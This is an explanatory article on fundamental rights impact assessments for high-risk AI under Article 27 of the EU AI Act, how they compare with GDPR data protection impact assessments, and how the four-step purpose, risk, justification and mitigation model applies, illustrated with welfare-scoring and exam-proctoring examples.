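# Four-step fundamental rights impact assessments for AI systems and how they compare with data protection impact assessments

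## What are data protection and fundamental rights impact assessments?

An impact assessment is a structured examination of how a project is likely to affect people. The organisation behind the project carries it out in advance, while it can still change the design or drop the plan. A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) examines the handling of personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required organisations in the EU to carry one out for risky uses of such data since it began to apply in May 2018. A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) examines how the use of an artificial intelligence (AI) system may affect any right, including rights that have little to do with data. The EU's 2024 AI Act made the FRIA a legal duty for certain organisations.

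The law specifies who must make these assessments much more clearly than how to make them, so several procedures have been proposed. In 2022 Heleen Janssen, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh published what is now the best-known four-step procedure, in which an organisation defines the purpose of its system, assesses the risks to people's rights, justifies those risks as proportionate, and mitigates them. The terms "risk" and "mitigation" come from risk management, while "proportionate" comes from constitutional law, where it has a fairly exact meaning.

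### Rights, interferences and violations

A fundamental right is a right of constitutional rank, which a legislature cannot remove by passing an ordinary law. The EU lists these rights in the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (the Charter), which has the same legal value as the EU treaties. They include respect for private life (Article 7), protection of personal data (Article 8), freedom of expression (Article 11) and effective judicial protection (Article 47). Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, treats "fundamental rights" and "human rights" as terms for similar rights, the first used in constitutional law and the second in international law.

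The Charter always binds the EU's institutions, but it binds member states only when they are implementing EU law. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights acknowledges in *Applying the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union* (2018) that practitioners are often unsure when this is the case. The Charter's rule on whom it binds does not mention companies, whose duties concerning Charter rights come mostly from legislation, including the GDPR and the AI Act.

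Most Charter rights can be limited. Any measure that limits a right interferes with it, however good the reasons, but the interference is a violation only if it fails the Charter's conditions for limiting rights. The threshold for an interference is low. In a quick guide, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that advises the EU's lawmakers on data protection, counts any collection, storage, use or disclosure of personal data as a limitation of the right to data protection (EDPS, 2020). The Court of Justice of the European Union takes a similar view, whether or not the information is sensitive or anyone has been inconvenienced, according to the EDPS's *Guidance for co-legislators on key elements of legislative proposals* (2025). An AI system that works on personal data therefore interferes with at least one Charter right from the first record it processes, and the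 main question is whether that interference is justified.

A dispute over identity cards shows the difference between interfering with a right and violating it. A German citizen wanted a card without fingerprints, the city of Wiesbaden refused, and a German court asked the Court of Justice whether the EU regulation that made two fingerprints compulsory was valid. In March 2024 the Court held that the rule limits the rights to private life and data protection. It also held that aims such as fighting forged cards and identity theft justify the limitation, according to its own summary, reprinted by IEU Monitoring (2024). The rule therefore interferes with those rights without violating them. The German court had been more doubtful, pointing out that the requirement reached 85% of the EU's population and involved very sensitive data, as passages in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU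 Case C-61/22 / Judgment* show. The Court still declared the regulation invalid because the legislature had adopted it on the wrong legal basis, but kept it in effect until 31 December 2026 at the latest, as it announced in *The mandatory insertion in identity cards of two fingerprints* (2024).

A few rights allow no such reasoning. The ban on torture and on inhuman or degrading treatment is absolute, so nobody may limit it for any purpose or weigh it against other interests.

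### The proportionality test

The conditions for limiting a right stand in Article 52(1) of the *Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union* (2012). The drafters took the wording from the Court's earlier case law, as the official explanations to *Article 52*, on the site of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, make clear. In its guidelines on proportionality, the EDPS (2019) treats the order of the conditions as fixed: a measure that fails at one point is unlawful, and there is no need to go on to the next. Spelled out, the conditions are these:

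1. Basis in law. A law must provide for the interference. People must be able to find that law and foresee how it will apply to them.
2. Respect for the essence of the right. The interference must leave the core of the right standing. If it empties the right, so that people can no longer exercise it, no aim can rescue it. Case law on where the core begins is thin.
3. Legitimate aim. The interference must genuinely serve an objective of general interest that the EU recognises, or protect the rights and freedoms of others. A vague aim causes trouble later, because nobody can judge whether a measure is necessary for a purpose that its authors have not pinned down.
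4. Suitability. The measure must be capable of achieving the aim. Most measures pass.
5. Necessity. There must be no less restrictive means that could reasonably achieve the aim just as effectively. Where personal data are concerned, the Court applies a strict version of this condition.
6. Balance. The importance of the aim must be in proportion to the seriousness of the interference.

In the final weighing, seriousness depends on the facts of the case. The EDPS draws several relevant factors from the Court's judgments: how sensitive the data are, how many people have access to them, whether they could reveal precise details of people's private lives, how large the operation is, and whether the people concerned know about it. Safeguards also count because they reduce the harm being weighed.

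The four conditions, from legitimate aim to balance, make up the proportionality test. The Court tends to use "proportionality" for the whole test, while the EDPS often uses it only for the balance and treats suitability as part of necessity.

The Court's 2014 judgment on the Data Retention Directive shows how this order works in practice. The directive required telecommunications companies to keep records of their customers' communications. On the EDPS's account, the Court first found that the directive respected the essence of the rights at stake, because it gave no access to the content of messages and required companies to protect the stored data against loss and alteration. The Court then found that the directive failed the necessity test, because it lacked clear and precise rules limiting the interference to what was strictly necessary. It therefore held the directive disproportionate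 without separately weighing crime-fighting against privacy. A year later, in Schrems, the Court held that legislation giving public authorities general access to the content of communications compromises the essence of the right to private life.

### The DPIA

Article 35 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires DPIAs. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, must carry one out before starting any processing likely to put people's "rights and freedoms" at high risk. It may hire someone else to do the work but stays accountable for it. It must seek advice from its data protection officer, if it has one, and the views of the people concerned "where appropriate".

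Three kinds of processing always count as high-risk under Article 35:

- automated evaluation of people, including profiling, that is systematic and extensive and leads to decisions that change their legal position or affect them just as seriously;
- large-scale use of health data and other data that the GDPR puts in a specially protected class, or of records of criminal convictions;
- large-scale systematic monitoring of publicly accessible areas.

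The list is open-ended, and national data protection authorities add lists of their own. To make it more predictable when a DPIA is required, the Article 29 Working Party, which then brought those authorities together, set out nine criteria in its *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017): scoring or profiling; automated decisions with significant effects; systematic monitoring; sensitive data; large scale; the combining of datasets; vulnerable people, including children, employees and asylum seekers; innovative technology; and processing that in itself keeps people from exercising a right or using a service. As a rule of thumb, processing that meets two criteria needs a DPIA, though one can be enough. For example, a hospital's system for genetic and health data needs a DPIA, but a single doctor's patient files and an online magazine's mailing list do not, even if the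 mailing list is large.

Most AI systems that make or prepare decisions about people would easily meet this threshold. Software that scores claims for welfare benefits appears to meet at least three of the criteria: it scores people, many claimants are vulnerable, and they can lose access to a service because of a bad score.

The controller then has to examine more than the name "data protection" suggests. The confusion is partly due to the drafting, because Article 35 asks for an assessment of the impact "on the protection of personal data", yet both the trigger and the required risk analysis refer to rights and freedoms in general. Under Article 1(2), the whole regulation aims to protect fundamental rights and freedoms, "in particular" data protection (*GDPR recitals and articles*, 2017). The Article 29 Working Party read "rights and freedoms" broadly, as primarily concerning data protection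 and privacy but possibly also involving freedom of speech, thought, movement and religion, the right to liberty and the prohibition of discrimination. On paper, then, a DPIA for the benefits software should cover discrimination against claimants as well as the security of their files.

The Working Party described the DPIA as a process for building and demonstrating compliance with the GDPR. A controller that skips a required DPIA, or does it wrongly, risks a fine of up to €10 million or, for a business, 2% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. If the residual risk (the risk left after mitigation) is high, the controller must consult the data protection authority before processing starts. The controller must also review whether the processing follows the DPIA when the risks change.

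Besides analysing risks, the controller has to assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, so ordinary organisations have to apply the constitutional test. In March 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Working Party, adopted a draft form for these assessments. The form, *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026), refers controllers to the EDPS's guides on necessity and proportionality. The EDPS wrote its proportionality guidelines for people who draft EU legislation, whereas a company's compliance staff answer to an employer that usually wants the project to go ahead. The form is voluntary, and controllers may use whatever method they like, as the Board stressed in *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026) when it opened a public consultation on the draft.

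### Providers, deployers and high-risk systems

The AI Act divides responsibility differently from the GDPR, between providers and deployers. The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. If a software company sells a program for scoring benefit claims to a city's welfare office, the company is the provider and the office is the deployer when it uses the program. The office will normally also be the controller of the claimants' data, so the same officials can have duties under both laws.

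Data protection practice already had a similar split. In the Article 29 Working Party's example, a smart meter manufacturer may prepare a DPIA for the product, but each utility company that installs the meters still has to carry out its own, because the risks depend on the specific use.

The AI Act imposes special duties for certain categories of AI system, which it calls high-risk. Mantelero describes the Act as primarily a product safety law built around a closed list of such cases. This list is narrower than the GDPR's open-ended test, under which the controller must judge whether a high risk is likely. Providers must also consider fundamental rights as part of the conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Article 27 separately requires certain deployers to carry out a FRIA (the Article 27 FRIA) for uses listed in Annex III of the Act.

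### Where the FRIA came from

The FRIA developed from two earlier kinds of assessment. The first is the human rights impact assessment, which companies use to identify and address the harm their projects do to human rights. The United Nations endorsed guiding principles on business and human rights in 2011, and consultants later assessed projects such as the Bisha mine in Eritrea. Mantelero sees three differences between this practice and the FRIA. First, companies mostly commissioned the older assessments after something had gone wrong, and were free to ignore the recommendations. Second, each assessment dealt with one site, whereas an AI product may be in use all over the world. Third, the assessments covered a wide range of rights, including social rights, whereas an AI product typically affects only a few.

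The FRIA's second predecessor is the DPIA, which developed from the privacy impact assessments of the mid-1990s. The FRIA takes from these assessments the practice of assessing a system before use and repeating the assessment as the technology or its surroundings change. DPIAs and FRIAs also both rely on expert judgement. Mantelero sees scope as the main difference, since a FRIA considers every right that a system may affect.

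By 2020, international organisations, academics and civil society groups were asking for assessments of this kind for AI. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, for instance, had recommended that states carry them out before buying an algorithmic system, during its development and throughout its use. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights also called for them that year in a report on AI, which included a chapter entitled *Fundamental rights impact assessment*. The agency argued that nobody can hard-code compliance with fundamental rights into software, because whether a violation occurs always depends on context. Each use of a system therefore needs its own assessment, although the assessments can follow a common pattern.

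The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act did not require a FRIA. According to Mantelero, the Commission stressed fundamental rights but failed to build them adequately into its risk-based scheme. He says the European Parliament secured the FRIA requirement in negotiations, despite the objection that the DPIA made it unnecessary. The requirement became law with the Act in June 2024. Mantelero, who offers his own template, calls the design of a method for assessing risks to fundamental rights the "elephant in the room" of the Act.

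## What does the EU AI Act require a FRIA to contain?

Under Article 27 of the AI Act, some organisations that deploy high-risk AI must describe in a FRIA how they will use the system, whom it may harm, and what they will do if harm occurs. They do not have to show that the use is justified. The duty takes effect on 2 December 2027.

The article has changed since the Act became law in 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duty by sixteen months and rewrote the paragraph on DPIAs. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

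### Who has to make one

An AI system can count as high-risk in two ways. Some systems are products, or safety components of products, covered by EU product legislation, such as lifts and medical devices. Article 27 does not apply to these. Others have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Article 27 exempts critical infrastructure, such as a system that keeps a water or electricity supply safe.

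In the other seven areas, the duty depends mostly on who the deployer is. Public bodies and private organisations that provide public services need a FRIA for every high-risk use. All deployers need one for systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those used to detect financial fraud, and for systems that assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance.

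Whether a deployer needs a FRIA depends on who it is and what it uses the system for. A city that filters job applications with an AI system must assess the effect on applicants' rights, but a supermarket chain using the same system need not. A bank needs a FRIA for the system that scores its borrowers, but probably not for the one that ranks its job applicants. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) notes that private employers do not need a FRIA unless they provide public services. It adds that the provider must still assess risks to fundamental rights as part of its risk management and pass the results on to deployers. This only partly makes up for the missing FRIA, because a provider cannot know every workplace where its system will be used.

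The provider can also remove the deployer's duty. A system with a use listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider makes that assessment and must document it before marketing the system. If the provider is right, Article 27 does not apply, even if the deployer is a public body.

Article 27 does not define "private entities providing public services", although the phrase helps determine who must carry out a FRIA. The wording alone does not make clear whether it includes, say, a housing association or a company that runs training courses for a job centre.

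### The six elements

RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the amended article in clean form. The assessment has six elements, which the welfare office that scores benefit claims would have to fill in roughly as follows:

- (a) Process. The deployer describes the procedures in which it will use the system, in line with the purpose the provider intended. The office would explain at what point a claim receives a score and what an official then does with it.
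- (b) Period and frequency. The deployer states for how long and how often it intends to use the system. Scoring every new claim affects far more people than scoring a yearly sample.
- (c) People affected. The deployer identifies the categories of people and groups that the system is likely to affect in this specific context. Claimants come first, but their children may live on the same benefit.
- (d) Risks of harm. The deployer sets out the specific risks to those people, taking into account the information that the provider must supply. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a bare list of things that could go wrong would seem to fall short.
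- (e) Human oversight. The deployer describes how it will put oversight measures into practice, following the provider's instructions for use.
- (f) Response. The deployer sets out what it will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and the ways in which people can complain.

Most of this is description. Someone who knows the office's procedures and has the provider's manual could write (a), (b) and (e) in an afternoon. The hard part is (d), and the article gives no method for it. It doesn't list which rights to check, provide a scale of severity, or set a threshold above which a risk is too high.

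Element (f) covers only what happens after a risk has materialised. Apart from human oversight, the list has no element for reducing risks beforehand. A DPIA, by contrast, must set out the measures that will address the risks. The GDPR also requires consultation with the authority about a high residual risk, but Article 27 does not. Under Article 27 alone, a deployer that finds a grave risk can record it, notify the authority and go ahead, although other law may prevent this. Article 27 also does not require the deployer to seek the views of the people concerned, which the GDPR sometimes requires.

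### Which rights count

Article 27 refers to "fundamental rights" without naming any. Lasek-Markey and Hogan searched the whole AI Act for mentions of rights, linked them to the Charter, and counted 23. They argue that AI can affect every substantive right in the Charter to varying degrees, and that the Act's wording may therefore understate the risk to fundamental rights.

This criticism is only partly right about the duty itself, because the article's open wording requires a deployer to consider any right its system affects, including those outside the 23. The criticism is stronger as a prediction about behaviour, because officials who have to fill in a form will probably consider only the rights the Act mentions.

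Lasek-Markey and Hogan's remedy draws on two theories that are unusual in EU law. Intersectionality is the study of how several disadvantages combine in one person. A scoring system might treat women and migrants acceptably on average but still treat migrant women badly, and an assessment that considers one group at a time would miss this. Vulnerability theory starts from the idea that everyone is vulnerable and examines how institutions reduce or increase that vulnerability. Both theories would mainly affect element (c), where the deployer decides which groups to consider. If the deployer defines those groups too broadly, it is unlikely to find the harm when it completes element (d).

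### The missing proportionality step

None of the six elements requires the deployer to apply the proportionality test. The deployer must state how it will use the system, but not whether a less intrusive method would work as well or whether the benefit justifies the harm to people's rights. Of the four steps, Article 27 covers purpose, risk assessment and, to some extent, mitigation, but omits justification. The welfare office could complete every element without considering whether it needs to score claimants at all.

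Article 27 does not require deployers to give even a one-paragraph justification, under Article 52(1) of the Charter, for interfering with fundamental rights. EU lawmakers gave one in recital 14 of the Digital Omnibus, which banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. They acknowledged that the bans interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but argued that the bans have a basis in law, pursue objectives of general interest, protect the rights of others, have a narrow scope, leave the essence of both freedoms intact, and are proportionate.

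Lasek-Markey and Hogan mention the weighing of rights only briefly. They expect market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that supervise AI systems under the Act, to judge whether a use complies with the Charter and to balance the rights involved, unless the matter goes to court. This would leave the proportionality test to an authority that receives a finished form. The authority would probably struggle to apply the test well from the six elements alone, since the deployer need not say which alternatives it considered or why it rejected them.

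Public bodies must still apply the test despite the omission, because the Charter binds national authorities when they implement EU law. If the system also needs a DPIA, the controller has to apply the test there, at least to the processing of personal data. The position of banks and insurers is less certain, because the Charter applies to companies mostly through legislation. Lasek-Markey and Hogan expect litigation over the Charter's "direct horizontal effect", that is, whether a person can rely on a Charter right directly against a private party.

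### Whether public bodies may assess more

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, an article in the European Journal of Law and Technology, reads Article 27 as a minimum standard. National authorities may therefore scrutinise a system more rigorously before they use it, for example by adding a proportionality step. The Act fully harmonises the duties of providers, so that AI products can circulate freely across the EU, but the article argues that a public body's decision to make a broader or deeper FRIA, or not to deploy the system at all, falls outside the scope of EU law. On this view, a software company that objected to such a decision would have no case under EU law.

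The article supports this with a parallel from the case law on free movement of goods. That case law separates rules about a product itself, which can obstruct trade between member states, from rules about "selling arrangements", such as when and where shops may sell it. Rules about selling arrangements generally escape challenge if they treat domestic and imported goods alike. A city's decision about whether and how to use an AI system would resemble a selling arrangement because it doesn't change the product or its access to the market.

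The Act expressly permits stricter national rules in some areas. Member states may adopt laws more favourable to workers, and more restrictive laws on police use of biometric identification after the event. Article 27 has no such clause, which might suggest that its list is complete. But those clauses concern legislation that binds others. A city that writes a longer assessment for its own use, or decides not to buy a system, imposes nothing on anyone else, and it would be odd if the Act obliged a public body to deploy a system it considered harmful. The argument for allowing more than Article 27 requires therefore seems fairly strong for individual decisions of this kind, but less secure for a national law that required every public body to make a broader FRIA.

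### First use, updates and notification

The deployer must complete the assessment before it first uses the system. "In similar cases" it may rely on an earlier FRIA or on the provider's existing impact assessment. The wording does not limit this to the deployer's own earlier FRIAs, so one city could perhaps reuse another's. The more broadly "similar" is read, the more this weakens the duty, and a broad reading would be hard to reconcile with the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' view that each use needs its own assessment.

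The deployer must update the information if it considers that any of the six elements has changed or is out of date. That judgment is the deployer's own, and the article sets no interval for checking. A welfare office that began by scoring a sample of claims and later scored all of them would have to revise element (b), and probably (d).

After completing the assessment, the deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the results and submit a filled-out template. For EU institutions, that authority is the EDPS. Deployers may be exempt from notifying in cases under Article 46(1), which lets an authority allow a system into use before its conformity assessment for exceptional reasons such as public security, but they must still carry out the assessment.

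Article 27 FRIAs routinely go to an authority, whereas a DPIA normally stays with the controller. Supervisors should therefore learn much more about how organisations use high-risk AI. But the article does not require the authority to approve a FRIA or reply to it.

### The old and new wording on DPIAs

Article 27(4) applies to deployers that have already met one of these duties through a DPIA, either under the GDPR or the directive on data protection in law enforcement. In the original version, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* still reproduces, the FRIA "shall complement" that DPIA. The word "complement" suggests that the FRIA adds what the DPIA lacks, but the paragraph did not explain whether the deployer could leave out the overlapping parts, had to repeat them, or should attach one document to the other.

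The Digital Omnibus kept the opening condition and replaced the rest. The deployer may now cross-reference the relevant sections of the DPIA in its FRIA, or copy the relevant parts into it. A new sentence in Article 27(5) requires the official template to allow both, where relevant.

The amendment makes a modest but useful change. It gives deployers the option of cross-referencing the DPIA, where the text previously said only that the FRIA "shall complement" it. It also implies that the FRIA remains a separate document, since the cross-references have to appear somewhere. The amendment does not bring the DPIA's proportionality analysis into the FRIA, because the paragraph applies where a DPIA already meets an obligation in Article 27, and assessing proportionality is not one of those obligations. A deployer can still choose to include that analysis.

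### When the duty starts

The duty was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for all high-risk uses in Annex III. According to its recitals, compliance had become more burdensome than expected because of delays in technical standards for providers and in setting up the national bodies that would supervise systems and assess their conformity. Neither delay has much to do with FRIAs in particular, but in August 2026 deployers would also have lacked the template they were supposed to submit.

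Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the new requirements will apply to systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if they are substantially modified after that date. A bank that has been scoring borrowers with the same system since 2025 may therefore never need an Article 27 FRIA for it. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the systems are not modified.

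This backstop fits awkwardly with Article 27, which requires an assessment before first use. By 2030 a welfare office may have been using an AI system to score claims for years. Presumably it will have to assess the system then, when it has better evidence of the system's effects but also more reason to defend it.

### The Commission's draft template

The Act requires the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to develop a questionnaire for deployers. The Commission published a draft on 16 November 2026, announced in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The AI Office wrote the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, and it follows the structure of Article 27(1). An accompanying draft notice gives guidance on which deployers need a FRIA, when they should make it, and how their duty relates to the provider's obligations,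 so it may settle some of the doubt about private organisations that provide public services.

Deployers will have to use the template, although the Act describes it as a way of making compliance simpler. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, likewise understands that they must use the final version and notify the authority of the results. The EDPB's draft form for DPIAs, by contrast, is voluntary. The Commission also plans an automated version of the FRIA template on its AI Act information platform, so that deployers can fill it in online.

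Anyone may comment on the draft until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also wants deployers to test it on one of their own systems, and gave them until 4 December 2026 to volunteer. If too many volunteer, it will select a balanced mix of uses, types and sizes of organisation, and member states. The tests should be a better guide than the written comments to whether ordinary staff can answer the questions about risk without help from a fundamental rights specialist.

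The template could make up for some of what Article 27 omits. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, welcomed the plan for a template and made ten recommendations, on the premise that effective FRIAs should take an approach based on fundamental rights. Its members have an official interest in the template because Article 77 gives authorities that protect fundamental rights their own role under the Act. But a questionnaire that follows the order of Article 27(1) would not naturally include a question about necessity or balance. The Commission would have to add one, and deployers could object that the law does not require it.

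### Penalties

Under the text of the AI Act, a deployer that skips a FRIA does not risk the Act's large fines. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the whole Act, shows which duties carry fines under Article 99 of up to €15 million or, for a business, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For deployers, the list includes the duties in Article 26 and the transparency duties in Article 50, but not the FRIA duty in Article 27. A bank therefore risks this fine if it breaches its Article 26 duty to tell borrowers that a high-risk system helps to decide on their loans, but not if it fails to write a FRIA.

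Lasek-Markey and Hogan go further and place Article 27 outside the scope of Article 99, which they consider a possible weakness. They are right that the Act contains no explicit sanction for breaching Article 27. But Article 99(1) also requires member states to lay down penalties for "any infringement" of the Act by operators, a term that includes deployers. Member states can therefore punish a missing FRIA with a fine, a warning or some other measure, and arguably must. The penalty will depend on the country, whereas the GDPR itself sets the maximum fine for a missing DPIA.

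A deployer could still face an EU-level fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to an authority's request. The ordinary notification of a FRIA is not a reply to a request, but answers to the authority's follow-up questions would fall under this rule.

Article 27 places the greatest burden on public bodies, but even national fines are uncertain for them because each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies. The threat is clearer for the EU's own institutions, which the EDPS can fine up to €750,000 for breaches of the Act other than the use of prohibited AI. But that provision refers to the non-compliance "of the AI system", so an institution might argue that it doesn't cover a missing document.

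Anyone with grounds to believe that an organisation has infringed the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account in its supervision. A benefit claimant could complain that the welfare office never made a FRIA, but only if the claimant knew that the office was using a high-risk system.

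## How does the four-step model work?

The model's four steps are purpose, risk assessment, justification and mitigation. Janssen, Seng Ah Lee and Singh proposed it in *Practical fundamental rights impact assessments* (2022), about a year and a half before the AI Act became law. Article 27 of the Act leaves out the justification step. The order of the steps is a weakness because whether a risk is proportionate depends partly on the safeguards, which the organisation chooses only in step 4, so it needs to return to step 3 afterwards.

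### The problem behind the model

The GDPR expects organisations to consider risks to fundamental rights when they carry out a DPIA. Janssen and colleagues saw this as difficult because people often regard rights as abstract, which makes the risks to them hard to assess, and because existing guidance on DPIAs dealt mostly with data protection rather than other rights.

Suppose a university wants to use software that films students while they sit exams at home and flags suspected cheating. Guidance focused on data protection would help the university decide how long to keep the recordings, but would be much less help in judging whether the software disadvantages disabled students or whether wrongly flagged students have a fair chance to respond. Janssen and colleagues feared that wider harms like these would go unaddressed, and that the public would lose trust in organisations that use AI.

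One of the three had already tried to solve the problem for private companies. Janssen (2020), in *An approach for a fundamental rights impact assessment to automated decision-making*, noted that companies were unsure how to interpret the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, and gave them four "benchmarks" to work through as part of a DPIA:

1. Identify the fundamental rights that may be at risk.
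2. Identify the risks that occur while the system is being designed and while it is in operation.
3. Balance the risks to fundamental rights against the controller's interests.
4. Establish how much control people have over the processing of their data.

The answers give the company a risk level, which indicates what type of measures it should consider. The company can also show the answers to the people concerned and to the supervisory authority.

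A Council of Europe working group was asked to design an assessment covering human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its mandate mentioned Janssen's work as an example to build on. The group's provisional draft, *Human Rights, Democracy and Rule of Law Impact Assessment of AI systems* (2021), described Janssen's 2020 approach as mostly centred on the GDPR, but also as a possible basis for a broader model.

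The 2022 model starts earlier than the 2020 approach, with the system's purpose and the division of responsibilities, and it makes adopting measures a separate step. It no longer has a separate step for people's control over their data. Weighing the risks is still the third step, before adopting measures.

### Step 1: purpose, tasks and responsibilities

In step 1, the organisation defines the system's purposes and tasks, and the responsibilities of the parties involved. A purpose is a result the organisation wants, and a task is something the system does to achieve it. For example, the university's purpose might be to prevent cheating, and the software's tasks might be to compare each student's face with an ID photo and flag unusual eye movements.

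The distinction matters because a careless or self-serving statement of purpose in step 1 can decide the proportionality test in step 3 in advance. If the purpose is to prevent cheating, the university can compare the software with other ways to do this, such as an invigilated exam hall or open-book questions. If the university writes that the purpose is to monitor students automatically, no alternative can achieve it, and the software passes the necessity test by definition.

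A precise description of the tasks also avoids disputes about what counts as AI. *Defining the scope of AI ADM system risk assessment* (2022), a chapter in a handbook on EU data protection law, criticises guidance documents for using broad terms such as "artificial intelligence". The term is ambiguous, and the boundary between AI techniques and other kinds of automated decision-making (ADM) is not always clear. If a description says that the exam software flags unusual eye movements, rather than just calling it "AI-supported", readers can ask how it would affect a student with a squint.

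This step covers responsibilities because the organisation often needs other parties' help to complete the assessment. The software's supplier knows whose faces it used to train the system, while the university decides whether a flag leads to an interview or an automatic fail. The staff who run exams can state the purpose but would need the supplier to explain the tasks. The university should check now whether the contract obliges the supplier to answer questions and correct faults, because steps 2 and 4 depend on the supplier's cooperation.

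ICTRecht's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA)* (2024), a Dutch template, shows what the written record could look like. It takes its list of rights from the 2022 article but otherwise follows the AI Act. The user describes why the system is being introduced, the problem it should solve, how it works, where its data come from, how its output will be used, and the role of each party from manufacturer to deployer. The user must also compare the purpose the provider developed the system for with the organisation's intended use, and explain any difference. That comparison would be useful in the four-step model too, since a system that works well for one purpose may be unreliable for another.

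### Step 2: risk assessment

In step 2, the organisation assesses "the risks regarding the system's development". Read literally, this wording is narrower than Janssen's 2020 approach, which also covered risks during operation. It would include risks from the supplier's choice of training data, but not the risk that an examiner trusts every flag without watching the recording.

However, the literal reading fits poorly with the rest of the model. Step 3 covers possible infringements of rights, most of which happen when someone uses the system. For example, poor training data harm a student only when the software fails to recognise her and locks her out of the exam. The organisation should therefore trace how development choices affect people when the system is used, and add the risks that come from the use itself.

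To do so, it needs to know which rights to look for. ICTRecht translated its list from the 2022 article, and the list shows how the abstract problem can become more manageable. In English it runs roughly as follows:

| Category | Rights |
|---|---|
| Privacy | Personal autonomy; private life; security of the home; physical and mental privacy; secrecy of communications; development of one's own identity; relational privacy; data protection |
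| Freedom | Thought and religion; expression; information; the press; association; education; freedom to conduct a business; property, including intellectual property |
| Equality | Equality before the law; non-discrimination |
| Solidarity | Access to social security, housing assistance and health care |
| Citizenship | The right to vote; good administration |
| Justice | Fair trial; access to the courts; effective legal assistance; a statement of reasons; access to documentation; the presumption of innocence |

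Seven of the list's 29 entries come from Article 7 of the Charter, on private life, and the list is most helpful for this article. Someone who checks the exam software only against "private life" may think only of the recordings, but with the separate entries they will also notice that the camera shows the student's bedroom (security of the home) and perhaps the people she lives with (relational privacy).

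The list omits other parts of the Charter, such as human dignity, the rights of the child, the right to asylum and fair working conditions. An employer or migration authority that relied on it would therefore overlook rights that are clearly important to its work. ICTRecht warns that the list is not exhaustive. The freedom to conduct a business and intellectual property will often be rights of the organisation or its supplier, so they are more likely to appear in step 3 as reasons for using the system than to be at risk from it.

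A list of rights is only half of what the organisation needs, because it still has to connect them to the system. ICTRecht's template requires four pieces of information for each risk: the negative consequences for people's rights, their cause, how likely they are, and how serious they would be. The template also comes with nine common risks already filled in:

- outdated, irrelevant, incomplete or inaccurate training data;
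- declining accuracy;
- inadequate quality control;
- drift away from the system's original purpose;
- results that nobody can explain or reproduce;
- unchecked bias;
- the lack of a proper backup plan;
- breaches of the GDPR;
- harm to the UN's sustainable development goals.

Most of these are faults in a system or its management, and the space for describing their impact on fundamental rights is blank. The user has to work out that declining accuracy in exam software means more false accusations, and that false accusations affect the right to education. A list of rights at the front of a form doesn't remove this difficulty, which Janssen and colleagues set out to address.

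No single person is likely to have all the necessary knowledge. Developers can say how often the face comparison fails, but students with disabilities may be the first to notice that the software treats their movements as suspicious. The model has no separate step for consulting the people affected. An organisation that wants their views, or has to seek them under the GDPR, would do best to ask for them here, while they can still influence both the justification and the measures.

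To judge in step 3 whether an interference is proportionate, the organisation needs more than a score from this step. It must know which right the interference affects, whose right it is, and whether the interference is certain or only possible. For example, the software will film every student but wrongly accuse only some of them.

### Step 3: justification

In step 3, the organisation justifies "why the risks of potential infringements on rights are proportionate". "Infringement" has to mean an interference with a right here, since a violation is an interference that cannot be justified.

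The organisation would do this by applying the proportionality test to each right identified in step 2, using the aim from step 1 and the seriousness of the interference from step 2. A useful record would state the argument for each right separately, name the alternatives the organisation considered, and explain why it rejected them. For example, a university that has compared the software with an exam hall can say how many students live too far away to attend. Without that comparison, it will probably write that remote monitoring is "necessary to ensure the integrity of examinations", a justification that applies equally to an exam hall.

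It is less clear which interests may count in favour of the system. Janssen's 2020 benchmark included the controller's own interests. Article 52(1) of the Charter, however, requires an interference with rights to serve an objective of general interest or protect the rights of others. Preventing fraud in public exams easily meets this condition. A company's wish to save on staff costs is harder to justify on these grounds, although the company could invoke its freedom to conduct a business. The more weight an organisation gives to its own convenience, the more step 3 resembles an ordinary cost-benefit analysis rather than the constitutional test.

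Human rights impact assessments generally look only for harm. The Council of Europe's working group considered whether an assessment of AI should let benefits offset that harm, and the group concluded in its draft that a complete approach should consider both the value of a system and the size and likelihood of the harm. But the draft limits this balancing. If an assessment finds a high risk that nobody can mitigate immediately, no one should develop or use the system until effective measures are in place.

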